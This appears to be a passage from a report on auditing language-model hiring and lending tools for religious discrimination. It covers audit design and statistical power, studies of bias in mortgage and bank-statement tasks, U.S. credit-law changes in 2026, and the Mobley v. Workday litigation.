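An audit with an 80% chance of finding the average penalty has only about a 10% chance of finding an interaction half as large. If it finds one, the estimate will probably be far too big, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect.

The same problem limits what Yemane's American experiment, the Belgian survey and Valfort's French experiment can show about interactions.

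The sixteenfold rule depends on what the auditor compares the interaction with. In the factorial model used for the European experiments, b₂ was the effect of being Muslim among majority applicants only. That effect is estimated from half the sample, so it is less precise than the average over everyone. An interaction half the size of b₂ therefore needs eight times the sample, not sixteen. Interactions can also exceed main effects. In An and colleagues' study, opposite racial gaps among men and women nearly canceled, leaving almost no overall gap in GPT-3.5's scores. If an auditor expects that pattern, planning separate tests for men and women makes more sense than starting with the average.

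### The same CV, a different score

Commercial screening tools can add a lot of random noise to scores. The British campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms in early 2026 and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. It created ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each. On one platform, Talenteria, scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for a legal job and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technical job. The other platform, Manatal, gave eight of ten identical technical applications a 28% match, but it gave the same ChatGPT-written CV both 55% and 78%.

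The differences could decide whether an application was rejected. When the group set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, two of the ten identical legal applications scored below that threshold. The platform did not apply the cut-off consistently, so not all of them ended up in the right folder. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scoring may involve some variability and said it had since updated its models and scoring.

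These tests did not vary religion or any other identity, and noise that affects everyone equally is not discrimination. But such noise makes a single pair of applications nearly worthless as evidence. If a Muslim applicant scored 5.5, then resubmitted the same CV with a Christian affiliation and scored 7.2, the difference would be no larger than the tool produced when identity did not change.

An auditor can use the range of ten scores to roughly estimate how many applications are needed. For normally distributed scores, ten values usually span about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation for the legal job was probably about 0.56 points. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 points would take about 120 applications for each religion, before allowing for variation between names, résumés and affiliations.

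Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces the noise but does not always remove it, and models can change over time. Facchini ran the same test on Claude Fable 5.1 twice, five weeks apart. The advantage for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a larger change than chance would readily explain. An auditor should submit the versions of each résumé close together and in random order. If one religion's applications went in during September and another's in October, a change in the model could look like bias.

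### Testing many faiths at once

The Connecticut researchers compared seven identities with a control group. If none of the seven had an effect, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%. Comparing every pair among the eight groups would take 28 tests and make at least one false positive more likely than not.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For seven tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.007 instead of 0.05. Compared with a single test, keeping an 80% chance of finding a given gap takes about 60% more data for seven tests and about 100% more for 28.

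The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni but loses slightly less statistical power. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest *p*-value, then a slightly easier threshold to each one after it, and stops at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of making even one.

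Correcting for multiple tests can make a result nonsignificant, as it did for the study's lending ratings. Judging from its confidence interval, the gap favoring Black applicants had a *p*-value of about 0.002, which would normally count as strong evidence. But when only one of 36 tests has a small *p*-value, that value has to be below 0.0014 to be significant. The same data would have produced a significant result if lending ratings had been the study's only planned test.

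An auditor should choose one main comparison before collecting data, still correct the others as a group, and report every estimate with its interval. An auditor mainly concerned about Muslim applicants can then add Buddhists, Sikhs and pagans without weakening the main test. But if the auditor looks at all the faiths and then reports the one with the largest gap, the correction has to cover all of them.

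### A sample plan

An audit of one model could vary name origin (majority or minority), affiliation (Christian, Muslim, secular or an invented faith) and gender, giving 16 versions of each résumé. The main test would compare Muslim with Christian applicants, averaged over origin and gender.

The auditor collects 400 borderline résumés, each matched to its own job advertisement, so that résumés and advertisements count as one source of variation. Each combination of origin and gender has 40 names, 160 in all, and every name appears with all four affiliations. The auditor also writes 20 sets of affiliations, each describing one role, such as keeping the accounts, at four matched organizations. Each résumé has 16 versions, one for each combination of origin, gender and affiliation, so submitting every version three times takes 400 × 16 × 3 = 19,200 requests.

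The standard deviations below are assumed values, in percentage points. The value of 30 for repeated requests fits a model that gives its usual answer about nine times in ten when sent the same text. The last two columns show how much each source adds to the squared standard error.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Number | Muslim–Christian gap | Difference in that gap between men and women |
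|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés with their advertisements | 10 | 400 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Affiliation sets | 3 | 20 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Names | 3 | 160 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| Repeated requests | 30 | 4,800 per religion | 0.375 | 1.500 |
| **Total** | | | **1.131** | **2.425** |
| **Standard error** | | | **1.06** | **1.56** |
| **Minimum detectable effect** | | | **3.0** | **4.4** |

For the difference between men and women, the contributions from names and requests are four times as large, as in the four-cell design. The contributions from résumés and affiliations stay the same because every résumé and affiliation set appears with both genders. This assumes that the difference between men and women varies across résumés and affiliations as much as the religious gap does. The same calculation applies to majority and minority names. Whether the religious penalty is especially large for, say, minority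 men is a three-way interaction with a minimum detectable effect of about 7.7 points, so the auditor should report it only as a description.

If the true religious gap is zero, this plan has about an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 3.1 points. Ruling out a 1-point gap would require a much larger audit.

The table also shows that submitting every version 30 times instead of three would take 192,000 requests and lower the main minimum detectable effect from 3.0 to 2.5 points. Writing 80 affiliation sets instead of 20 would lower it by the same amount with no extra requests. With only one set, the minimum detectable effect would be 8.7 points, and unlimited requests would barely change it.

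The auditor should assign names and affiliation sets to résumés at random, then check that each group received résumés of equal quality. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested different wordings of their instructions on a subset of applications, their schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. In one version this produced an apparent gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants, which disappeared when they compared the same applications. The audit planned here could go wrong in a similar way if the auditor cycled through 40 names and 20 affiliation sets in order, because each name would always be paired with the same set.

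Attenuation applies here too, so the measured gap will understate the model's reaction to religion if the model misses some of the signals.

Before the full audit, a pilot should replace the assumed standard deviations with estimates, which requires a fair number of affiliation sets. If the religious gap varied by 6 points between affiliation sets instead of 3, the minimum detectable effect for the main comparison would rise from 3.0 to 4.4 points.

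## Lending: mortgage audits, foreign-sounding names and the missing record of religion

Lenders also judge people from written applications, so researchers can test them much as they test employers. Few lending tests cover religion, however. Of the tests of language models described so far, MIRAGE's lending task has only placeholder results, and Vohra and Ravikiran's loan applications varied only race and gender. In the one real result on religion, GPT-3.5-turbo slightly favored Muslim loan applicants over Jewish and Buddhist ones.

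### Emails to mortgage lenders

Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, tested 5,181 American mortgage loan originators, who help customers apply for mortgages but do not approve them. In spring 2012 they sent each originator two emails, a week apart, asking about things like interest rates, fees or available loans. The sender's name suggested a white or a Black man. Each email gave a high credit score (700 to 750), a low one (600 to 650) or no score.

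Originators answered 68.3% of the emails sent under white names and 65.7% of those sent under Black names. Among the 3,882 originators who received one of each, 17.9% answered only the email under the white name and 16.1% answered only the one under the Black name, a net difference of 1.8 points (*p* = 0.057).

A high credit score raised the reply rate by 3.70 percentage points compared with a low one, and the two groups' scores differed by 100 points on average. A Black name lowered the reply rate by 2.63 percentage points, so Hanson and colleagues calculate that it had about the same effect as a credit score 71 points lower (2.63 ÷ 3.70 × 100). The 71 is very rough because both reply-rate gaps have margins of error of around two percentage points.

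The researchers deliberately kept religion out of the experiment by dropping most names of Muslim or Jewish origin, though they kept Jamal, an Arabic name. Someone auditing for religious discrimination would need the names they dropped.

Their results for credit scores may still be relevant to religious discrimination. Originators answered 65.8% of emails without a score, the same rate as for emails with a low score. Some Muslims avoid interest-bearing loans for religious reasons, and a person who has never borrowed may have no credit score. A lender or model that treats a missing score like a bad one would disadvantage these applicants without inferring anyone's religion. However, the emails gave no reason for leaving out the score, so some originators may have suspected the customer of hiding a bad one.

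### Loan officers and borrowers in India

The best evidence on religion in human lending comes from bank records, not a correspondence audit. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016) studied 2.9 million borrowers at a large state-owned Indian bank between 1999 and 2005. The bank regularly rotated the head officers of its branches, so borrowers sometimes gained or lost an officer from their own group, defined as a minority religion or, among Hindus, one of four official caste categories. The researchers compared each group's borrowing under officers from inside and outside the group.

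A group's share of the branch's new lending was about 6.5 percentage points higher when the officer was from the same group. Borrowers from the officer's group also put up about 4 rupees less collateral for every 100 rupees they owed. A year later, they were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be more than 60 days late with a payment, compared with an average of 8.6%, and this improvement lasted even if the officer had left by then.

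If officers had been favoring weak borrowers from their own group, repayment should have worsened. Fisman and colleagues conclude that a shared background probably helped officers judge borrowers or communicate with them, though they cannot rule out every kind of favoritism.

The effect was generally larger for minority religions than for Hindu castes, and largest for Muslims. The estimate of 0.66 for Muslims is hard to believe, because they were only 6% of borrowers and the effect would be 66 percentage points of a branch's new lending if the estimate is on the same scale as the average effect. The finding that the effect was largest for Muslims is more credible than its estimated size.

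About 94% of the head officers were Hindu, so a Muslim borrower rarely dealt with a Muslim officer. A researcher who recorded only the borrowers' religion could find that Muslims got less credit and blame hostility toward Muslims, even if officers of every religion lent more to their own group. A correspondence audit of human lenders has the same problem, because the gap may depend on who reads the application, so the auditor should record the officers' religion where possible.

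### The same mortgage application in two neighborhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested whether language models react to the racial makeup of an applicant's neighborhood. They started with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in five states had denied, all from neighborhoods that were at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian. For each application, they made a second version using the figures for a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area, which produced 8,373 pairs.

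Both versions listed the same income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan compared with the value of the home). They differed in the neighborhood's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. Four small open models had to approve or deny each application and choose the reasons for any denial from a standard list of nine.

The researchers ran every pair with no special instruction and with three different warnings against bias. The table shows how much more often each model denied the minority-neighborhood version, in percentage points.

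| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighborhood | Obey fair-lending law | Act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1 denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighborhood was changed to a white one. The averages in the table weight 15 combinations of state and group equally, although one has 44 pairs and another has 1,690. Without an instruction, Llama-3.1's average gap is 12.0 points, but it falls to about 10.4 if every pair has equal weight.

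These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The public data do not include credit scores or savings, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that models with so little information may have relied more on the neighborhood. They also did not test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use. Because neighborhood incomes matched only to within 10%, a small part of the gaps could come from income differences.

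The study calls the neighborhood a proxy because the prompt never gives the applicant's race. But the prompt states the neighborhood's minority percentage, which a lender has no good reason to include. A real system is more likely to receive an address, and the study does not show whether these models would infer a neighborhood's makeup from that.

#### The reasons for denial

When a model denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority neighborhood. Mistral is the clearest example. It denied 20.9% of the applications in each version for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, so an audit of its decisions would have found no disparity. But it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority version and 2.6 for the white one. It chose "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones, based on about 78 pairs.

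Llama-Open-Finance, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history as a reason for denying applications, although the prompt contained nothing about it. It did so in 52.6% of denials for applicants in Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the same applicants in white neighborhoods.

American rules require lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit. Applicants need those reasons to know what to correct or dispute, and "other" doesn't tell them.

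#### Instructions against bias

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. The instruction to ignore the neighborhood worked best. It cut Llama-3.1's gap by about half but slightly widened Qwen's. Llama-3.1 also began to cite credit history more often for minority neighborhoods. Telling the models to act as fair-lending examiners increased the gap in three of the four.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that instructions against bias make models more likely to give minority neighborhoods the vague reason "other," but their counts support this for only two of the three instructions. They made 60 comparisons, testing four models on 15 combinations of state and group. Without an instruction, models chose "other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 comparisons. That number rose to 35 with the instruction to obey the law and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15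 with the instruction to ignore the neighborhood.

A lender could avoid much of the problem by leaving the minority percentage out of the prompt.

#### Could a neighborhood stand in for religion?

An address can reveal religion. Orthodox Jews who do not drive on the Sabbath need to live within walking distance of a synagogue, and some immigrant communities settle around a mosque or temple. A model that gave lower scores to applicants from these neighborhoods would deny more Jewish or Muslim applicants, even if it had no information about their faith.

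The study does not show that this happens. The prompt gave one percentage for all minorities combined, so a model could not tell a Black neighborhood from a Hispanic one, let alone identify a Muslim one. The percentage would also miss many religious neighborhoods, because American census figures of this kind count most Jews and Arab Americans as white. A heavily Orthodox Jewish or Arab American area could have served as one of the white comparison neighborhoods.

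To test for religious discrimination, an auditor could keep the neighborhood's income and minority percentage the same and vary a local detail, such as whether the home is next to a mosque, a church or a library.

### Deposits from people with foreign-sounding names

A mortgage file can also contain the names of people who have sent the applicant money. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as assistants answering loan officers' questions about applicants' bank statements. In one experiment, they added a deposit to an artificial statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin."

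On average, the models listed the deposit as possibly foreign in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and 74.0% when it was not. But the 74.0% figure includes names in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script, which would rarely appear on an American bank statement. The table separates the two ways of writing the names, using averages calculated from the published results for each model.

| Language of the name | In Latin letters | In its own script |
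|---|---|---|
| English | 15.7% | – |
| French | 42.9% | – |
| Spanish | 50.0% | – |
| Hindi | 38.6% | 92.9% |
| Arabic | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| Chinese | 77.1% | 91.4% |

When every name is in Latin letters, the average for the five other languages is about 50%, so the gap with English shrinks from 58 to 35 points. The gap is still large and differs greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed every Arabic name in Latin letters, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed none that way.

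The models listed Arabic names in Latin letters exactly as often as French ones. This suggests they were reacting to foreignness in general, not to Islam. But with only ten names per language, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also could not separate religion from origin.

#### From a flagged deposit to a loan decision

Toles and colleagues did not test whether these errors changed any loan decisions, but they could. Suppose a borrower needs $40,000 for a house purchase and has $45,000, including $8,000 from an uncle named Mohammed. The model lists the uncle's deposit as possibly foreign, and the loan officer asks for proof of its source. If the paperwork is late or incomplete, the officer may exclude the $8,000, which leaves the borrower $3,000 short. The lender could record the reason for denial as "insufficient cash" or "unverifiable information," neither of which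 would show that a name played a part.

Most errors would not lead to a denial. When names were written in Latin letters, the models flagged Arabic names about 27 percentage points more often than English ones. If we assume, using invented rates, that one flag in five led the officer to exclude a deposit and one excluded deposit in ten caused a denial, the denial rate would rise by about half a percentage point (0.27 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0054). Extra paperwork and delay would presumably be much more common than denials.

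Deleting the borrower's name would not prevent this, because the model reacts to the sender's name. An auditor of a lending system should therefore vary the names of relatives, employers and others in the file as well as the applicant's.

Toles and colleagues reduced the error by having models rate their confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and keeping only those rated 5. The models then listed 4.3% of Arabic names in Latin letters, down from 42.9%, and no longer listed any English names. The new prompt also told the models to reason aloud and state their assumptions, so the confidence ratings may not explain all of the improvement.

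Another test used hawala, an informal way of sending money that is common in South Asia and the Middle East. The researchers added hawala and similar payments to the bank statements, then asked questions that had nothing to do with foreign money. Gemini included these payments in its answers 23 points more often than payments through ordinary foreign services such as Alipay, while Claude included them 7 points less often.

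Many users of hawala are Muslim, so a model that treats it as suspicious could disadvantage Muslim borrowers. But each result seems to rest on only seven questions. Gemini included the hawala payment in four of the seven, compared with an average of about two for the ordinary services.

### Religious language in financial advice

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) tested religion directly, but in financial advice rather than loan decisions. Khan, Umer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial advisor to a client about buying a house, life insurance or global stocks. The prompts described the advisor and the client as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion. Three researchers ran all the combinations on the free versions of the models, starting in May 2025, and collected 432 emails.

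Only 13% to 18% of each model's emails were free of religious language, and the researchers count the rest as biased. That standard seems too broad, because a prompt to write as a Hindu advisor to a Hindu client could reasonably be read as a request to make religion the point of the email. When the prompt gave no religion for either person, the emails never contained religious language.

When the advisor was religious and the prompt did not mention the client's religion, the email drew on the advisor's faith in 21 of 27 combinations of model, topic and religion. This result is more worrying because a real client could find such an email presumptuous or offensive.

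Khan and colleagues did not study whether the recommendations themselves differed, so their results don't show whether approvals or interest rates would differ. Wording could still affect what a client buys. Some emails to Muslim clients mentioned Sharia-compliant investments, which follow Islamic rules such as the ban on interest. The suggestion could help, or it could steer a client who never asked for it toward a more expensive product. An auditor could test for this by asking for a specific mortgage recommendation and comparing the total cost across religions.

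### What credit law says about religion

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits American lenders from discriminating against applicants because of religion, race, national origin, sex, age or certain other traits in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's religion.

To help regulators look for discrimination, federal rules require mortgage lenders to collect applicants' ethnicity, race and sex, but not their religion. Agarwal and colleagues report from public data that lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for standard home-purchase loans in 2023. Without a record of religion, nobody can calculate the same rates for Muslims, Jews or Christians.

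Lenders who don't ask about religion have a harder time discriminating on that basis, but any discrimination is also harder to detect. A correspondence audit avoids this problem because the auditor invents the applicants and knows which religion each one signals. Regulation B also allows lenders to ask about religion when testing their own compliance.

#### The 2026 change on disparate impact

Until 2026, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, so a lender could be liable for a neutral policy because of its effects. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, proposed ending this liability. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the final rule, issued on April 22, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and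 restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026) took effect on July 21, and the agency describes the changes as clarifying what the Act requires.

The main argument for the change is about the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The agency also pointed out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every discrimination law, according to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). Winthrop adds that the change could reduce banks' compliance costs and legal risk.

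Critics argue that the change removes a way to catch unintentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the change guts the agency's enforcement of fair-lending law. The objection is especially relevant to language models because a lender may not know why its model marks an applicant down, and intent is hard to prove.

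The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination "because of" religion and other traits. But the Court relied partly on other language in that law, so the decision does not settle whether ECOA allows such claims. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, so the CFPB's change matters most for other credit, such as car loans and credit cards.

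Disparate treatment remains illegal, so the CFPB's change gives no defense to a lender whose model rejects applicants because they seem Muslim. The change would matter to a Muslim applicant for a car loan who has no credit score because of a religious objection to interest. Under the CFPB's reading, that applicant could not use the Act to challenge a rule against lending to people without scores unless the lender had adopted the rule to exclude Muslims.

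The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. California's legislature, by contrast, passed a bill to strengthen the state's own enforcement in lending and housing, according to Place (2026) in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

On October 29, the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the NCLC, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. The lawsuit is the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

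## Disparate impact in court: Mobley v. Workday and the limits of audit evidence

Disparate-impact liability has a firmer legal basis in American employment law than in credit law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The best-known attempt to apply it to AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, age, disability and sex, not religion, but the rulings give some idea of how a religious claim would fare.

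### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

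That July, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) allowed the amended complaint's disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed its claims of intentional discrimination. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a violation plausible. The ruling therefore did not determine whether Workday discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

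Lin compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer. How much the record proves depends on how often such applications normally succeed. The chance of 100 straight rejections would be about 3 in 100,000 if one in ten normally passed the screen, but about 13% if one in fifty did. All the applications also came from one person, so any weakness in his résumé could have counted against him every time.

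Mobley's complaint also cited studies of biased algorithms and a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned after it disadvantaged women. Lin accepted these as support for the allegation that Workday's software caused the disparity. An audit showing religious bias in a similar model could therefore help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss, but at trial the plaintiff would need evidence about the defendant's own system.

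Workday also argued that Mobley had never disclosed his race or age. Lin answered that the software could plausibly have inferred them from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. The complaint lists zip codes, colleges and "membership in certain groups" as possible clues. Membership in a Muslim student association would fit the last category.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

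Workday argued that Title VII did not cover it because it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. But the statute defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Lin held that a software vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, even if a program does the rejecting.

A software vendor is not an employer's agent if its program only applies a rule the employer chose. The maker of a spreadsheet, for example, is not the agent of an employer who uses it to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. Workday's software allegedly does more, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

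The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Mobley. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief that April arguing that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of employers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin accepted the agent argument but rejected the employment agency argument, because an employment agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

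At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers do not know what it does. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew. Without agent liability, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. The same would be true of a tool that rejected everyone who listed a mosque on their résumé.

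Many employers now build their own screeners by writing a prompt for a general-purpose model. An employer who tells the model to reject anyone unavailable on Saturdays is using it much like the spreadsheet. An employer who asks it to pick the best candidates is delegating the judgment to the model, whose developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring. The 2024 ruling doesn't settle whether that developer is an agent.

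### The age collective

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations." An applicant falls within that phrase if:

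- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire; and
- the employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

It is still unclear what counts as a recommendation. One Workday tool compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. The court told the parties to discuss what should count as a recommendation.

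Workday objected that employers use different features and that any effect would vary between them. The court replied that a plaintiff can use statistics to prove the overall effect of a common system even if some employers show no disparity. The size of the case did not change the court's decision either. Workday had reported that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period, and estimated that the invitation to join the case could reach hundreds of millions of people.

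The court later extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and approved a plan for notifying people in December 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) set out a procedure in which an outside administrator checks whether each person applied to an employer that used Workday's AI features. The certification is preliminary, so Workday can ask the court to break up the collective after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

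Religious plaintiffs could not use this procedure, which comes from the age-discrimination statute. Under Title VII they would have to meet the stricter requirements for a class action. Class members would also be harder to identify. The court expected that graduation years would often reveal who was over 40, but an applicant file has no equally reliable sign that someone is a Muslim or a Seventh-day Adventist.

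### The 2026 rulings

On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. HR Dive reported that she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed the plaintiffs to correct them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the order changed little.

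The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on June 22 Lin allowed most of it to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed the California claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to bring claims under California law. Lin dismissed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff without judging its merits, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

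The disability claim is the most relevant to religion. According to HR Dive, one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software rejected her because of proxies for illness, such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. A similar proxy for religion might be a two-year résumé gap that fits a Mormon mission. But Maatman and colleagues describe the June dispute as being about whether the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations, so the ruling only weakly supports the proxy theory.

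In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has four steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular employment practice, such as a test or a cut-off score. If the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff can treat the whole process as one practice.
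2. The plaintiff shows that the practice causes a disparity between groups.
3. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The Supreme Court introduced disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and test requirements that excluded Black workers. Most later cases concern race or sex, but the version of the legal test that Lin quoted comes from a case about religion, *Bolden-Hardge v. Office of the California State Controller* (2023). A Jehovah's Witness objected to a loyalty oath that California required of its employees, and the federal appeals court for the western states allowed her claim to proceed.

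With a language model, the particular practice could be the model, the prompt or the cut-off. The fourth step may be easier than with human recruiters, because an expert can rerun the employer's past applications with a different prompt and compare the results. If deleting one instruction removes the disparity without making the shortlist worse, the employer would struggle to justify keeping that instruction.

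### The four-fifths rule

Lawyers often measure a disparity with the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule refers to race, sex and ethnic groups, so applying it to religion is an analogy.

The four-fifths rule does not determine whether a disparity is illegal. Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not, depending partly on statistical significance. A Supreme Court plurality in 1988 described the rule as no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts." Courts also use significance tests, often asking whether the disparity is more than two or three standard deviations from what chance would produce.

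The two measures can disagree, as these invented cases show:

| Muslim applicants | Other applicants | Ratio | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of 10,000 | 50% of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 3% of 10,000 | 5% of 10,000 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| 25% of 40 | 40% of 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.9 |

In the last row the ratio is well below 0.80, but with only 40 Muslim applicants the difference could be chance. Most employers receive few applications from any one religious minority, so this problem would be common. At Workday's scale, by contrast, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group and a selection rate near 50%, a gap of 0.14 percentage points would be enough.

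The first row could describe a proven case of religious bias. Suppose an auditor proves that a model advances 50% of applicants with a secular affiliation and 48% of the same applicants with a Muslim one. If the real applicants are equally qualified, the ratio is 0.96 and passes easily. Yet among 100,000 Muslim applicants, the model would reject 2,000 who would have advanced with a secular affiliation.

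The penalty is also 2 points in the second row, but there the ratio fails the four-fifths test. A 2-point penalty puts the ratio below four-fifths only when the other group's selection rate is under 10%, so an auditor who reports the ratio should also report both selection rates.

#### Connecticut v. Teal

Good results later in the hiring process do not excuse a discriminatory screen. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for supervisor to pass a written test. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white ones passed, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that the final result showed no discrimination against Black candidates.

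The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, and the promotions did nothing for the Black candidates whom the test had eliminated. By the same reasoning, an employer whose model wrongly screens out Muslim applicants cannot defend itself by pointing out that its recruiters hired many of the Muslims who got through.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an aggregate bias audit while systematically screening people out.

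### A Saturday rule that the audit misses

Conversely, a model can have a severe disparate impact without a paired gap. Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone who cannot work on Saturdays. Among applicants who keep a Saturday Sabbath, 40% say they can work on Saturdays, perhaps because they are willing to make exceptions, compared with 95% of other applicants. The selection-rate ratio is 40 ÷ 95 = 0.42.

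An audit whose paired résumés state the same availability would still find no gap, and the auditor could honestly report that the model does not react to signs of Judaism.

The ratio also depends on how the plaintiffs define the group. If they compare all Jewish applicants with everyone else, and only 20% of the Jewish applicants keep the Sabbath, the group's pass rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 95% = 84%. The ratio rises to 0.88 and passes. Title VII defines religion to include observance and practice, which is a good argument for comparing Sabbath observers instead, but an employer would probably contest that comparison.

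An auditor can do better by varying availability. Let *d* be how much Saturday unavailability lowers an applicant's chance of passing, and let *u* be the share of each group who are unavailable. If nothing else differs between the groups:

Gap in selection rates = *d* × (*u* for observers − *u* for others)

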